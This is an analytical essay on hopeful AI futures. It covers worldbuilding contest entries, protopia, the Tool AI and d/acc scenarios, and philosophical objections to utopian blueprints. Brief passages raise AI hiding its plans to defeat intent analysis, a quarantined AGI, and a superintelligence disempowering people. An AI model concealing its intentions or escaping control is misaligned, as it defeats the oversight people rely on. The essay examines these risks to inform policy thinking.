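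The economist Robin Hanson, who invented futarchy, writes in *Futarchy Futurism* that it is "finally seeing some substantial trials, 25 years after its invention". The trials make Wagner's idea more credible, but the long wait for them makes it less credible that futarchy would transform national governments by the 2040s, as he imagines. Futarchy also carries a risk of corruption. Goodell Ugalde, in *How Markets Price Reality*, argues that prediction markets are becoming a problem for public institutions because they attach financial incentives to public processes as well as to outcomes. For example, an official who could delay a vote could bet on the delay.

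Markets are also poorly suited to the story's most important task, convincing governments that misaligned AI could kill everyone. Nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will go extinct, so traders have little reason to price that risk accurately. They could bet on nearer events, such as whether a new AI will fail a safety test, but someone would first have to work out which tests give a useful warning.

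The Flash Crash War has a believable mechanism, but its size and timing required a great deal of luck. Wagner named it after the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices suddenly plunged. That precedent makes the runaway loop between military AIs plausible. But the war had to frighten both countries without killing many people, and it had to happen before anyone built a truly superhuman AI. A day of panic could instead have convinced each side that it needed faster military AI.

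Wagner gives two reasons for the superpowers to cooperate afterwards. They share an interest in avoiding extinction, and the far future will be so strange that it makes little sense to ask which country "won". He compares their position to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose a society's rules without knowing their own place in it. This argument works only if governments feel equally uncertain. One that believed it was a year ahead in AI might prefer to keep its lead. Control over chips is a more dependable part of the plan because it would give the signatories a way to enforce the agreement.

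Daily life in this 2045 is comfortable and busy. Nobody has to work for a living, but there is so much to build that expert construction crews fly around the world on private jets. Other people earn money by hosting parties or entering sailing competitions. Virtual reality lets people work from anywhere, so surfers or heavy-metal fans can agree to move to the same small town. The main remaining problem is that nobody has solved alignment. The Accords are provisional, and Wagner thought the odds might be against even this cooperative world.

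### "Core Central"

Wagner's governments learn to cooperate and then keep the most powerful AI in the laboratory. In "Core Central", the AI itself brings governments together.

The story begins with several AIs running out of control. Funding for alignment rises sharply from the late 2020s, and countries require AI systems to be aligned and explainable. They impose sanctions on nations that refuse, according to a reader's notes on the site of BlueDot Impact, which runs AI safety courses. By 2040 researchers have built an AGI based on the general structure of the human brain. Its central part, Core Central, runs on an underground supercomputer in Antarctica. Core Central directs a network of largely independent Cores that help to run continents, regions and services, according to *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022) from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where five of the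 seven authors worked. Most people rarely notice the Cores and deal instead with cheerful, often embodied AIs called Avatars, who work as teachers, doctors, therapists and diplomats.

The turning point comes when governments start to use the Cores in their own administration. When a country joins, its standard of living soon rises above its neighbours', so they join too. By 2043 every government has joined, and in 2045 the world is about to vote on whether to become a single country. Competition is again the reason to join, which is believable but also worrying, because a government that had let an AI run its hospitals and economy for years might find it very hard to leave.

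An organisation of about 10,000 people and many AIs checks that the Cores stay aligned, but the organisation was itself set up by an AI. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode on their world, team members John Burden and Henry Shevlin accepted that the organisation could only keep a well-aligned system aligned, and could not have aligned it in the first place. For the initial alignment, the story relies on intent analysis, a technique that lets people find out what an AI plans to do before it acts. The safety of this world therefore depends on intent analysis, but the entry doesn't explain how it works. Nobody yet knows how to do it reliably, and an AI clever enough to hide its plans might defeat it.

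People live longer and are gradually becoming free from the need to work. But the Cores collect enormous amounts of personal data, and some of it is leaked for political purposes. The authors thought people could probably opt out, though those who shared their data would get more help. Some communities oppose the union and want weaker AIs of their own. The authors hoped the world would address these communities' concerns, but had no particular solution. Asked about a Core that came to care more about composing beautiful music than about its job, the authors said it might get a different role, or Core Central might remove it as if it were a cancer.

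One of the authors admitted being uneasy about the power gap between countries that used the Cores and countries that didn't: "I'm still not sure how I feel about this part." This doubt concerns both whether the future would be good and whether it would happen.

### "To Light"

Yass entered the contest mainly because he saw people say its requirements were hard or even impossible to meet. He thought they had a good point but that their argument left gaps he could use. In his world, researchers find ways to inspect AIs for danger before release, and the results frighten countries into building a safe AGI together.

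That global alliance is the turning point, and both fear and easier contact help bring it about. By 2037 the average virtual reality user spends almost 90% of their waking hours in it, through headsets the size of ordinary glasses, so people from rival organisations can meet as easily as colleagues. In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about "To Light", Yass wondered whether an arms race would even be possible with everyone "essentially in the same room". An arms race probably would be possible, because governments and companies can decide who enters a virtual room, and friendly scientists can still keep secrets. The alliance controls the AGI until it is safe to release. Yass thinks an AI that really cared about people would then hand control back to them, and in his story the AGI eventually merges with humanity.

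Drones shaped like doves deliver free packets of Brightmoss, a living medicine that prevents most diseases and greatly extends life. People can also undergo "tempering", a kind of mind uploading that makes them more intelligent and lets them live indefinitely. Some move to huge structures around the sun. Everyone receives an equal share of humanity's future resources, along with the best possible financial advice. Yass hopes this might keep wealth fairly equal without further redistribution, but allows that continued redistribution might be necessary. The hope seems doubtful. If two people with equal shares earned 5% a year, and one reinvested the returns while the other spent them, the first would have about seven times as much after forty years.

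Some people in Yass's world still refuse Brightmoss, grow old and die. In a comment on Wagner's *Here are the finalists from FLI’s $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, Yass explained that communities without screens tell a false story that the medicine comes from a flesh-eating fungus. He considers each of these deaths a tragedy, but thinks a good future must leave room for people who choose differently. A choice based on a rumour is less free than it looks, so his world still needs a way to correct the rumour without forcing anyone to take the medicine.

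Yass added an appendix that looks at his proposals in what he called a "brighter and harsher light". He told the Future of Life Institute that before the contest he could see no answer to international rivalry, and that he had now thought of one, with "no guarantee that that solution will work". He also had no concrete idea of how tempering would be done. That gap matters much less, because people could work out tempering later with the help of a safe AGI, but without the alliance they might never have a safe AGI.

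### "Hall of Mirrors"

Vassar's world reaches 2045 with very little cooperation. Western governments lose the public's trust after COVID, and the dollar collapses in the 2030s. A few large companies keep essential goods moving. AI tools are everywhere, but each is good only at certain tasks. Most people can't tell these tools from AGI, so hardly anyone funds AGI research. DeepMind builds the only AGI, Siren, and quarantines it so strictly that staff even monitor people who have heard its music.

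In Vassar's world, people survive without a treaty or other great turning point, because high computing costs, political disputes and a shortage of experts slow AGI down and because the quarantine holds. The quarantine has to work every day, and Vassar expects that people will eventually need a more permanent solution.

In the Future of Life Institute's *Imagine* episode about the entry, Vassar described people living in separate media bubbles. In the largest, which is Chinese, machines coach people to show gratitude to their parents. Hundreds of millions of people elsewhere are probably trapped in pornographic worlds. Most office workers spend their days on office politics, then recover with AI therapists. Travel and energy are very cheap, medicine is better, and children learn four or five times as fast. But most people owe more than they own and live on credit that governments keep extending.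 Because cryptocurrency hides wealth so well, kidnapping gangs have some of the best records of who is rich.

It is hard to say whether this world meets the contest's requirement that people would like to live there. Vassar thought visitors from our time would find it more addictive than frightening, but that is weak support, because people can want to stay somewhere only because they are addicted to it.

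Vassar regarded the world as close to a best case. He thought it more than 70% likely, and perhaps more than 80%, that such a system would collapse well before 2045. He called it "extremely contrived" that AGI would develop even as fast as in his story and that people would handle it well enough to have more than a fraction of a percent chance of survival. He argued that living safely with an AGI outside quarantine would take thousands of years' worth of progress in philosophy, which nobody could achieve in twenty years. This explains his pessimism but not how he arrived at such a low figure. He actually expected humanity to survive, because he thought AGI would develop much more slowly than in "Hall of Mirrors". By mid-2026, however, the median forecast on Metaculus was that AGI would arrive in 2030.

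### Replacing luck with something people can do

Wagner warned readers not to treat his story as evidence that alignment would work itself out. In the real world, he wrote, "I don't think we'll be so lucky." The story can still suggest things to do, but anyone using it to plan has to find a way to cause each lucky event or prepare for a future in which it doesn't happen.

The successful experiments in government are the easiest part of the story to bring about on purpose. Wagner suggests finding organisations that will try futarchy and problems it is good at solving, and running small trials in new cities with their own laws. A city council could use a prediction market to forecast how many people would ride a proposed bus route, then check a year later whether the market or its own planners had been more accurate. If the planners were consistently more accurate, supporters of futarchy would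 know that this part of the story was wrong long before they tried to reform Congress.

Diplomats could draft something like the Delhi Accords now, before a war. Governments frightened by a real incident might stay willing to sign for only a few weeks, and a finished draft would let them act in that time. Armed forces could also require a person to approve any deployment that an AI recommends, which would slow the kind of loop that caused the Flash Crash War.

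The timing is harder to fix. Wagner wrote that better governance might help a great deal by 2070 but not by 2030. If AGI arrives around 2030, his reforms would come too late to guide its creation, though they could still help governments deal with the consequences. He recommends that different people work on governance and technical alignment research in parallel, so his story gives no reason to move money away from alignment research.

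If people survive only because AGI comes slowly, as Vassar admits, a reader who agrees with him should try to slow it down and has no reason to promote AI therapists or media bubbles. But the delay in "Hall of Mirrors" comes largely from high costs and political quarrels that nobody arranged for safety, so the story shows why a delay would be valuable but offers little guidance on how to cause one.

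It is uncertain whether governments in Yass's alliance would act on a warning. Officials could say in advance what evidence about an AI would persuade them to stop its release. If two of them would never accept the same evidence, it would be useful to learn that early. "Core Central" raises a different problem, because its authors weren't sure they liked how power is distributed in it. A country that wanted the benefits could insist on keeping enough trained staff to run its own services, and could test whether it had enough by switching its Core off for a week each year.

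The worlds also can't all serve as plans at once, because Wagner's signatories keep their most advanced AI away from the public, while the governments in "Core Central" let theirs help run the world. A reader who liked both stories would still have to choose, and the contest ranked neither above the other, since both came second. The reader whose notes appear on the BlueDot Impact site listed the main steps of both worlds and of "To Light", gave up on understanding what a Core was, and concluded, "This was less helpful than I thought it would be."

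## Protopia and pathways: asking for better instead of perfect

Entrants in the 2022 contest had to explain how people in their worlds built AGI, controlled it and stayed at peace. Kevin Kelly, who helped found the technology magazine *Wired*, asks only for a future that keeps getting slightly better without ever becoming perfect, and in 2011 he coined the word "protopia" for it. Eklof (2024), in a talk for a Unitarian church in Spokane, recalls that critics kept calling Kelly a utopian because he was optimistic about technology, and that Kelly answered that he had never met a utopia he would want to live in.

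In a later, fuller account, Kelly describes progress as a cycle. An invention solves one problem and creates another, as ships led to shipwrecks and cheap food led to obesity. People then invent something to deal with the new problem, and that invention creates problems too. The problems never end, but each cycle leaves people with a few more choices. Three hundred years ago most people could only be farmers, farmers' wives or perhaps bakers, and now someone can be a mathematician or a web designer. Kelly puts the gain at 1% or 2% a year, too small to notice except in retrospect.

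The exact rate matters a great deal over a long period. In 300 years, growth of 1% a year multiplies a quantity by about 20, and 2% a year by about 380. Kelly doesn't say what the percentage measures. He also writes that the world can be 49% bad and still make progress, which confuses how good the world is with whether it is improving. A world could stay 51% good every year without getting better, or be 90% bad and improving quickly.

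### What protopia avoids

Kelly's protopia avoids the three faults that Karnofsky found in descriptions of utopia. Life there isn't dull, because there is always another problem to solve. It isn't homogeneous, because Kelly wants people to have more options and doesn't tell them how to live. It isn't alien, because next year will look much like this one.

That last protection weakens with time. Small improvements led from Benjamin Franklin's day to heart transplants, which would shock him, and three more centuries of them might shock today's readers just as much. Protopia is easier to like than utopia partly because Kelly describes the next step but not where the steps lead.

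Kelly's claim that problems drive progress has also drawn criticism. In a 2016 article in Spanish, González Pascual treats protopia as part of late capitalism's tendency to expect technology to perfect society. He connects it with theodicy, the attempt to explain why a good God permits evil. The comparison is partly fair. Obesity may be an acceptable consequence of ending famine, but a company selling unhealthy food could use the same reasoning to excuse avoidable harm. Kelly's partial answer is that people should keep measuring the harms of each invention and look for remedies.

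Kelly accepts that protopia fails if a disaster such as a nuclear war interrupts the compounding. For people who study existential risk, preventing such a disaster comes first. Suppose the world gets 1% better each year but also runs a 1% annual risk of losing everything. After a century, a surviving world would be 2.7 times as good as today's, but the chance of surviving that long would be only 37%. The expected value is 2.7 × 0.37, or about 1 times today's value, so a hundred years of progress would gain nothing on average. Halving the annual risk would help about as much as raising the rate of improvement from 1% to 1.5%.

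Protopia is a weak target. Kelly's advice to expand people's options favours science over war, but like "everyone flourishes", it doesn't help anyone choose between slowing AI down and speeding it up. Statistics on health or literacy can show whether life is improving, though they rarely show which policy caused the improvement.

### The Existential Hope program

The Foresight Institute's Existential Hope program tries to be more specific. The institute created it to collect positive and possible futures, so that more people would commit to a better one, and to start mapping the developments and obstacles on the way. The program has publicised "Cities of Orare", a world set in 2045 in which a technology for collective intelligence spreads across Africa and lets more people take part in government. In "Rising Choir", which came second in a worldbuilding challenge run by Foresight itself, advanced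 AI and robots are part of everyday life. Foresight's *Existential Hope Worldbuilding* episode on that entry justifies the method by asking what people can do now to bring such futures about.

In February 2024, the program also held a two-day hackathon in San Francisco with the Future of Life Institute (FLI). The Foresight Institute's *XHope TAI Institutions Hackathon* (2024) describes its purpose as helping to create institutions that could steer transformative AI. A worldbuilding course followed a year later. According to FLI, it teaches "backcasting", which means starting from a desired future and working back to the present.

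The Future of Life Institute now helps pay for this work. Its grant notice, *Foresight Institute* (2026), recommends $485,000 to expand the program and produce "compelling, actionable visions". The program's most serious attempt to make its visions actionable is a pair of scenarios from August 2025.

### The Tool AI pathway

The Foresight Institute's *AI Pathways* presents two scenarios as plausible futures and doesn't choose between them. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers, who runs the program, selected futures that people often mention but seldom describe in practical detail. They wrote the scenarios after interviewing experts and revised the drafts in response to the experts' comments. Each scenario includes a timeline to 2035, the conditions that would make it possible, and its tensions.

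The first scenario is about Tool AI, meaning advanced but controllable systems, often narrow in scope, that help people without replacing their judgement. Researchers would still use AI to look for new drugs or materials, but companies would not build general systems that pursue goals by themselves. Anthony Aguirre, who contributed to the scenario, had already argued in *Keep The Future Human* that people could get almost everything they want from AGI this way. He worries about systems that are autonomous, general and highly capable all at once. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but neither general nor very capable, and a small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable, so he considers both fairly safe.

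Tools can still put people out of work, since one lawyer with a very good tool might do the work of ten. Petrini and Erkers therefore include capital dividend funds, which would own shares in AI infrastructure, robot fleets and automated factories and pay the returns to citizens. They accept that poverty would remain a problem. A commenter on the EA Forum was more hopeful and expected demand for physical work to lift most people out of poverty until robots took those jobs as well. But office workers who had lost their jobs would compete for this work too, which could hold down wages.

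The scenario depends most of all on people choosing it. Each company has a reason to build agents if its rivals might, so a general preference for tools isn't enough. Liability law could help, because a company that had to pay for any damage its agents caused while unsupervised might prefer to sell something less independent. Companies would still need to believe that courts in other countries would be as strict.

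Nearly every expert Petrini and Erkers interviewed preferred a Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". An EA Forum commenter had asked 39 people on the forum about AI policy, and only one had voted to ban agents. Someone from the project replied that the experts saw Tool AI as a great solution but "mostly interim", and that they might have reacted differently to a permanent arrangement. The experts liked keeping the option of building AGI later, when society was better prepared.

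Suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 60% chance of going well if built now and a 90% chance if built after ten years of preparation. If someone breaks the agreement to wait and builds it in secret, the chance is only 40%. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of a breach is below 60%, since at 60% the overall chance of AGI going well is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.6, the same as building it now. This calculation leaves out people who would die in the meantime of diseases that AGI could have cured, but it shows that the case for waiting depends heavily on enforcement and on how much people would learn while they waited.

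### The d/acc pathway

The second scenario is based on an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) says the name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to speed up technology in general, but to favour technologies that help them defend themselves over those that help them do harm. His main fear was that superintelligent AI would bring about either doom or an irreversible loss of human control.

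Much of the scenario concerns ordinary infrastructure. Towns run small power grids with solar panels and batteries. These grids earn money by trading electricity and can disconnect from the national grid in an emergency. Software shifts demand between the national grid, local batteries and electric cars. Container farms and seed cooperatives provide a minimum supply of food alongside large-scale agriculture. Scientists divide their careers between universities, open-source projects, companies and prediction markets, so they depend less on any one institution.

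Petrini and Erkers write that this happens because equipment gets cheaper and new sources of income make local power profitable as well as environmentally helpful. The successful projects sell services to the national grid rather than trying to replace it. The main problem they acknowledge is that rich communities can afford several days of backup power and poor ones can't, so a disaster would hurt poor communities most.

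The EA Forum commenter disputed several of these details, arguing that batteries are still far too expensive to store days of electricity, that farms relying on artificial light waste energy, and that most scientists would rather specialise. Earning money from a battery can also conflict with keeping it for emergencies, because the owner earns money by discharging it when prices are high, but it protects a hospital only if it is full when the power fails. Someone would have to pay to keep part of it in reserve.

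These objections are possible because the scenario is specific. A town that liked the idea could disconnect its grid for a day and see how long the clinic's lights stayed on, which gives it a clearer goal than "resilience". But that goal is surviving blackouts, and a superintelligence that wanted to disempower people would have many other ways to do it.

Spreading advanced AI widely creates a harder problem, because it helps prevent a few companies from holding all the power but can also help criminals. CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures*, a set of scenarios from a European think tank, gives the example of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Society needs strong defences before it relies on these models, so Buterin's strategy works only if the defences come early enough.

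The two pathways could help each other, since better defences would reduce the pressure on governments to match a rival's AI. Erkers discussed ways of combining them in the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025). But Tool AI needs an authority that can stop people from building AGI, and d/acc is meant to keep any authority from becoming too strong. Control over a few large data centres might satisfy both for a while, but it would stop working if people learned to build AGI on much cheaper equipment.

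### Forecasts of the milestones

Foresight worked with Metaculus to turn key milestones from both scenarios into forecasting questions. It also offered $5,000, split among eight people, for the most useful comments. That competition ended in November 2025, but the questions remain open for forecasts until 2030. Judging comments made sense because nobody could know by then whose forecasts were accurate.

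A forecast can show that a step is unlikely without showing why. If forecasters gave a capital dividend fund a 5% chance by 2030, they might think such funds are unworkable, or only that no politician is proposing one. It would be more useful to ask them how likely the fund would be if a government commission recommended it, and how likely if none did. The difference between the two estimates would help campaigners judge whether a commission was worth pursuing.

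Other Metaculus forecasts bear on whether Tool AI could last. In June 2026 the median forecast for the first general AI system was February 2033, with a range from March 2029 to June 2041. The median fluctuates, and another from the middle of the year was November 2030. Both dates fall before the Tool AI scenario ends in 2035, so forecasters thought it more likely than not that someone would build general AI by then. They were more optimistic about defence and saw an 85% chance that the US would pass a law requiring cybersecurity around AI models before 2030, though only 59 people had forecast this.

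### Whether Tool AI is still possible

When the scenarios appeared in 2025, companies were already selling early agents. By late 2026, agents were common and could do long tasks with little supervision. A world that never adopts autonomous AI is therefore no longer possible, and advocates of Tool AI now have to persuade customers to give up agents, which is harder than persuading a company not to launch them.

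Aguirre's version is still possible in principle, because it allows some autonomy as long as the system isn't also general and highly capable. But the same model can be either a tool or an agent. A programmer can write a short loop that prompts a chatbot for the next step, carries it out, feeds back the result and repeats. Rules about how companies train models would not prevent this. Governments would also need rules about what programs may let a model do, such as allowing it to prepare a bank payment but requiring a person to send it. Even then, an employee who had to approve 500 payments a day might start approving them without reading them.

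Such limits have some political support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for humans to stay in charge of AI, and its supporters include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. The coalition is broad, and its unions can bargain over how employers use AI. But a company selling AI agents could also say that its customers remain in charge. The coalition will be easier to judge when its members have to choose between particular laws.

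Tool AI is thus still a realistic choice for a hospital, ministry or army that wants a person to make certain decisions. It is much less realistic as a description of the whole world, unless AI progress slows for some other reason. In CFG's scenarios, progress levels off and narrower systems become dominant without anyone having to enforce restraint. *AI in 2035*, by the blogger stdm, likewise bases its hopeful future on there being no major leap towards AGI. Kokotajlo's complaint about "easy mode" applies to futures like these, though Petrini and Erkers partly avoid it by making restraint something people have to choose.

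### What the new prizes reward

Contests multiplied in 2025 and 2026, both inside and outside the existential-risk community. Existential Hope's $10,000 AI Futures Challenge most resembled FLI's 2022 contest. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* page lists a first prize of $5,000 and five $1,000 prizes for categories such as best institution and best visuals. Judges looked for imagination, coherence, hopefulness, and ambition that stayed close enough to the present "that you could trace a path there". The last criterion requires steps, which a vision needs if it is to serve as a target, but an entrant could meet it with steps that nobody is likely to take.

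Some worlds in the course's gallery resemble the AI Pathways scenarios. In "Promptopia 2035", AI exists mainly as Tool AI, and in "The Dawn of the Living Council", open-source AI replaces failed corporate networks. The resemblance is only weak evidence that the public finds these futures attractive, because every entrant had to take the course, and its guest lecturers include Aguirre, the economists Anton Korinek and Glen Weyl, and Foresight's co-founder Christine Peterson, all of whom contributed to AI Pathways.

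By contrast, the program's meme prize asked for a hopeful image of the future that was "scientifically grounded". The Foresight Institute's *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize* complained that the best-known images are dystopian, such as *Black Mirror* or the AI that turns everything into paperclips. The first round's judges came largely from the same circles, and Authorlink's *10k prize for a meme not a joke* lists members from Foresight and FLI. In 2026 the Existential Hope team picked the finalists and the Foresight community voted for the winner. Such a vote is a reasonable test of which picture appeals to people who already share Foresight's hopes, but a poor test of whether the picture could come true or would move anyone else.

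The Protopian Prize comes mostly from outside the existential-risk community. Metagov, a group that works on online self-governance, runs it, and Kelly is a judge. The prize defines a protopian future as achievable and optimistic, with continuous progress instead of "revolutionary leaps". Another judge, the novelist Karl Schroeder, wrote in *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like* that he wanted things to improve "because of concrete actions we know we can take". One of the two $5,000 awards is for a story about AI built for public benefit, perhaps under collective ownership, and the other is for a story about democratic institutions. Because the characters still face obstacles as they work towards a better future, writers can have conflict without making a good society depend on someone's hidden suffering.

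The Future Vision XPRIZE, also from outside the community, drew more than 2,500 entries. Google's *The Gifted wins Future Vision XPRIZE* (2026) presents the winner as a trailer. A good trailer can get millions of people who would never read a scenario report excited about a future, but it has hardly any time to show how people get there. Google sells AI, so viewers may reasonably wonder, as Amodei did about his own company, whether a hopeful picture is partly an advertisement.

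GPU World's *What if the world had one GPU per person?* offers the most money of the written contests, with $100,000 in prizes and $40,000 for the winner. It falls between the two groups. Its judges are the novelist Neal Stephenson, the investor Matt Huang and Gwern Branwen, a writer long associated with LessWrong. Huang's firm Paradigm is a backer. Entrants must imagine that frontier AI progress stopped on 1 September 2026 but chips kept getting cheaper. By 2040 in this scenario, everyone has the equivalent of one powerful chip and can use a model as good as 2026's best at any time.

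Even without smarter AI, that would be an enormous change. GPU World says factories make only a few million suitable chips a year. At five million a year, the world would have about 70 million more by 2040. Providing the equivalent of 8 billion would take more than a hundredfold improvement in production and efficiency combined. The organisers ask what that much computing power would do to schools, medicine and poor countries, and whether it would lead to constant surveillance, so an entry doesn't have to be hopeful. They expect to announce the winners in December 2026.

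### Does protopia avoid the hard question?

Readers can easily agree on a future in which AI helps doctors and nobody has built a superintelligence, because they don't have to decide who would control it, whether it would obey, or what people would do once it no longer needed them. Kelly writes that "we don't need a singularity", the Protopian Prize leaves out revolutionary leaps, and GPU World rules out superhuman AI in its premise. A critic could say these visions are popular for the same reason as Karnofsky's world without cancer, which changes so little that hardly anyone objects to it.

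This criticism is mostly right about Kelly. His cycle works only if people survive each new problem long enough to solve it. He expects AI to create the greatest problems we have ever had, and thinks it will take decades to understand its benefits and drawbacks. If a misaligned superintelligence arrived sooner than that, people might not get a second attempt. Improving hospitals by 1% a year would not protect them, and Kelly advises preventing catastrophes in general but doesn't say what to do about this one.

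GPU World is easier to defend. Its organisers openly assume that progress has stopped, and someone can learn a lot about how today's AI might affect Nigeria or Peru without sharing that assumption. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the winning story as a plan for 2040.

In the Tool AI scenario, Petrini and Erkers take the position that people should not build superintelligence yet. This favours, for example, research on narrow scientific tools over research on general agents. But people can agree on an "interim" without settling how long it should last. One expert might want to wait three years until safety tests improve, while another might hope the interim never ends. They could support the same law in 2027 and oppose each other by 2030. They would discover this disagreement sooner if each wrote down what evidence would persuade them to let someone build AGI.

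## Designs that leave the good life open

The experts who liked Tool AI as an interim arrangement did not have to agree on what should follow it. Several philosophers and bloggers have built visions on similar openness. They describe conditions in which people could choose good lives, or find out what a good life is, but say little about the lives themselves. Most share a long-standing distrust of detailed plans for an ideal society.

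### The case against blueprints

The philosopher Karl Popper (1948), in *Utopia and Violence*, argued that utopian blueprints lead to tyranny even when the planners mean well. A planner who thinks political action is rational only if it serves a final goal has to fix that goal first. But science can't choose between final goals, and argument won't always settle disagreements about them. The work will also take so long that people will change their minds before it is finished. Changing the goal each time could undo earlier progress, so the planner has to silence critics to keep the goal fixed.

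Popper was open to ambitious reform and thought an international police force could work. He advised people to attack "concrete miseries" directly, for example with a minimum income or new hospitals, and to leave happiness to private life. He thought people agree much more readily about evils than about ideals, which fits the high scores for single properties in Karnofsky's poll.

His argument is weakest where he assumes that a change of goal may waste the work already done. Almost any good society needs healthy people who can read, so a government could build schools and hospitals now and revise its ideal later. The argument is much stronger against plans that require people to suffer for decades and benefit them only if the final goal is reached.

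Isaiah Berlin, a historian of ideas, thought no society could contain every good thing, because good things conflict. The Great Ideas (2022) reprints an address in which his examples include justice and mercy, and knowledge and happiness, since learning that you have an incurable disease won't make you happier. *Beware of the Passionate Idealist* (2014) quotes his warning that the search for a single ideal for all humanity "invariably leads to coercion". "Invariably" is too strong, since a monastery can pursue one ideal with volunteers, and coercion also requires power over people who disagree. Philosophy Break describes his further objection that children who get what their parents longed for will face new problems, so a perfect state wouldn't stay perfect.

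Karl Marx and Friedrich Engels wanted a socialist society but refused to describe it in detail. Among other socialists, Charles Fourier had written hour-by-hour work schedules for his ideal community, and Robert Owen had written divorce rules with cooling-off periods. In *On Marxian Utopophobia*, Leopold reconstructs three reasons Marx and Engels had for refusing and rejects them all.

One objection to blueprints is that they are undemocratic, because they take away future people's freedom to design their own society. Leopold replies that a guidebook may recommend the Eiffel Tower, but a tourist who hates heights can ignore it. This is a good defence of books, but it is less reassuring about instructions to a powerful AI, which might carry out a plan whether or not later generations liked it, as the AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" did.

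Marx also thought accurate blueprints impossible. In 1881 he told a Dutch socialist that nobody could say what a socialist government should do first, because that would depend on circumstances nobody could yet know. Leopold compares such blueprints to plans for your own life. A fifteen-year plan won't account for an unexpected job offer or a death in the family, but making one still gives you more control over what happens.

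The remaining objection to blueprints is that they are unnecessary, because the new society is already growing inside the old one. On this view, socialists are like midwives, who deliver a baby but don't design it. Leopold finds nothing in Marx and Engels that explains what would guarantee that the new society turns out well, and he thinks some of the disasters of the twentieth century partly reflect a failure to think about institutions in advance. Refusing to plan can still be good tactics, as Nozick observed, because a vague picture lets every follower assume that it contains exactly what they want.

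### Nozick's framework for utopias

Nozick's *A Framework for Utopia*, the last chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), starts with a thought experiment. You can create any world by imagining it, including its inhabitants, but they can do the same and leave for worlds of their own. You aren't allowed to imagine people who want nothing more than to obey you. A world will last only if none of its inhabitants can imagine another lasting world they would prefer, so anyone you exploited would leave.

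Nozick's closest real-life approximation to utopia is a society of many voluntary communities. Anyone may start a community, join one that admits them, or leave. He calls this a meta-utopia, where people can try out utopias without forcing them on others. To show that no single utopia would suit everyone, he asks readers to pick any utopia they have read about and imagine Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor, Henry Ford and dozens of others living in it together.

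He would recommend the framework even if one kind of society were best for everybody, because he doubts that anyone could design it from scratch. Instead, people would filter communities by leaving the bad ones and copying the good ones, and each round would give the next founders better ideas.

The filter works only if people can readily leave. Bader points out in *The framework for utopia* that a community may be stable because moving is hard or because someone is coercing its members. If life elsewhere would be better by 10 units but moving would make people worse off by 15, they will stay, and a mediocre community will survive. Bader adds that people can choose their community but not the framework, so someone who wants everyone to live under one faith cannot have that.

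Nozick admits he hasn't solved the problem of children. They need to know what other communities are like, but their parents may not want them to hear about "a community of great sexual freedom" a hundred miles away. He worries much less about adults, whose communities may ban books or restrict their sex lives if they agreed to this when they joined. He even thinks a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery, which would destroy the right to leave that the rest of his framework depends on.

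A commune can require its own members to share equally, but nobody may force one community to support another. Someone with no money and few skills might find that no community will admit them. The right to leave would then be of very little use to them, particularly if their old community demanded repayment for their education.

Some central authority also has to stop communities from invading one another. Nozick leaves the question of how to control that authority to the existing literature on checks and balances. AGI would make controlling it harder, because a community with much better AI could overpower its neighbours, and an authority strong enough to prevent this might be impossible to remove. *The Mechanics of Meta-Utopia?* (Ramsahoye, 2026) re-examines the framework with AGI in mind. In one section, Aaron Aggarwal sets the danger of takeover by one culture against the danger of "Meta-Dystopian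 Enclosure".

### Scott Alexander's Archipelago

In Scott Alexander's *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), a wizard reveals a chain of empty islands and gives a ship to any group large enough to found a colony. Most groups write a charter and admit only people who accept it. A central government, UniGov, prevents wars, stops pollution that harms other islands, and keeps communities from broadcasting unwanted media at one another.

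Alexander wanted self-governing communities because individual freedom doesn't protect people from their surroundings. When he was on a diet, his colleagues kept leaving open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge, and he kept eating them. A community of dieters could ban the boxes.

Anyone who wants to leave can go to a UniGov embassy and get free transport to an island that will take them, and the capital accepts everybody. Alexander imagines conservative Christians whose daughter is an atheist and a lesbian. To protect children like her, UniGov enforces laws on child-rearing and makes every child take a class about the other communities and how to reach them. This is a better answer than Nozick's, but it breaks the promise that each community may decide how much it hears from outside. A ten-year-old who knows how to leave may also be unable to face leaving her parents.

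If anyone uses "the slightest amount of coercion" to keep the daughter at home, UniGov burns the city. Even allowing for comic exaggeration, this penalty would hurt many of the people it was meant to protect. Someone would also have to judge whether a mother who says her heart will break is coercing her daughter.

Alexander handles money more carefully. Rich communities would pay taxes to help poor ones. Parents who used an island's expensive schools and then moved away to avoid its taxes would pay a higher rate in their new home. He suggests sending the extra tax to UniGov, so that nobody has to fund a community that oppressed them.

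He doubts that free transport would be enough. Americans can move between fifty states with different laws, and many say they would prefer Canada, but few move for political reasons. Their jobs, friends and families keep them where they are. He therefore offers the islands as a standard for comparison rather than a plan, and expects online communities to provide some of the same benefits without requiring anyone to move.

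### Karnofsky's four doors

Karnofsky makes moving between worlds almost effortless by assuming digital people, whose minds run on computers. Each citizen starts in a waiting room with four doors, which lead to different worlds from his spectrum of utopias. The spectrum runs from today's world without its obvious evils to one of constant pleasure. Anyone may add another door, including one to a world with its own waiting room.

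Citizens also choose how they will reconsider. One person might keep a pass code that brings her back to the room at any moment, while another might forget the room exists and find herself there again after ten years. People live long enough to spend about two lifetimes of 60 or 70 years behind each door.

The option to forget creates a new way for people to be harmed. A woman in a cruel marriage could suffer for years without knowing she could leave, and in Karnofsky's design, people who remember the waiting room can't reliably convince those who chose to forget. She could be recalled early if she was in great distress, but someone would have to decide how much distress was enough.

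If people felt constant pleasure, their contentment would be no better evidence that their lives were good than it was for Stephen in "Failed Utopia #4-2", so they would need their ordinary feelings back before reconsidering how they live.

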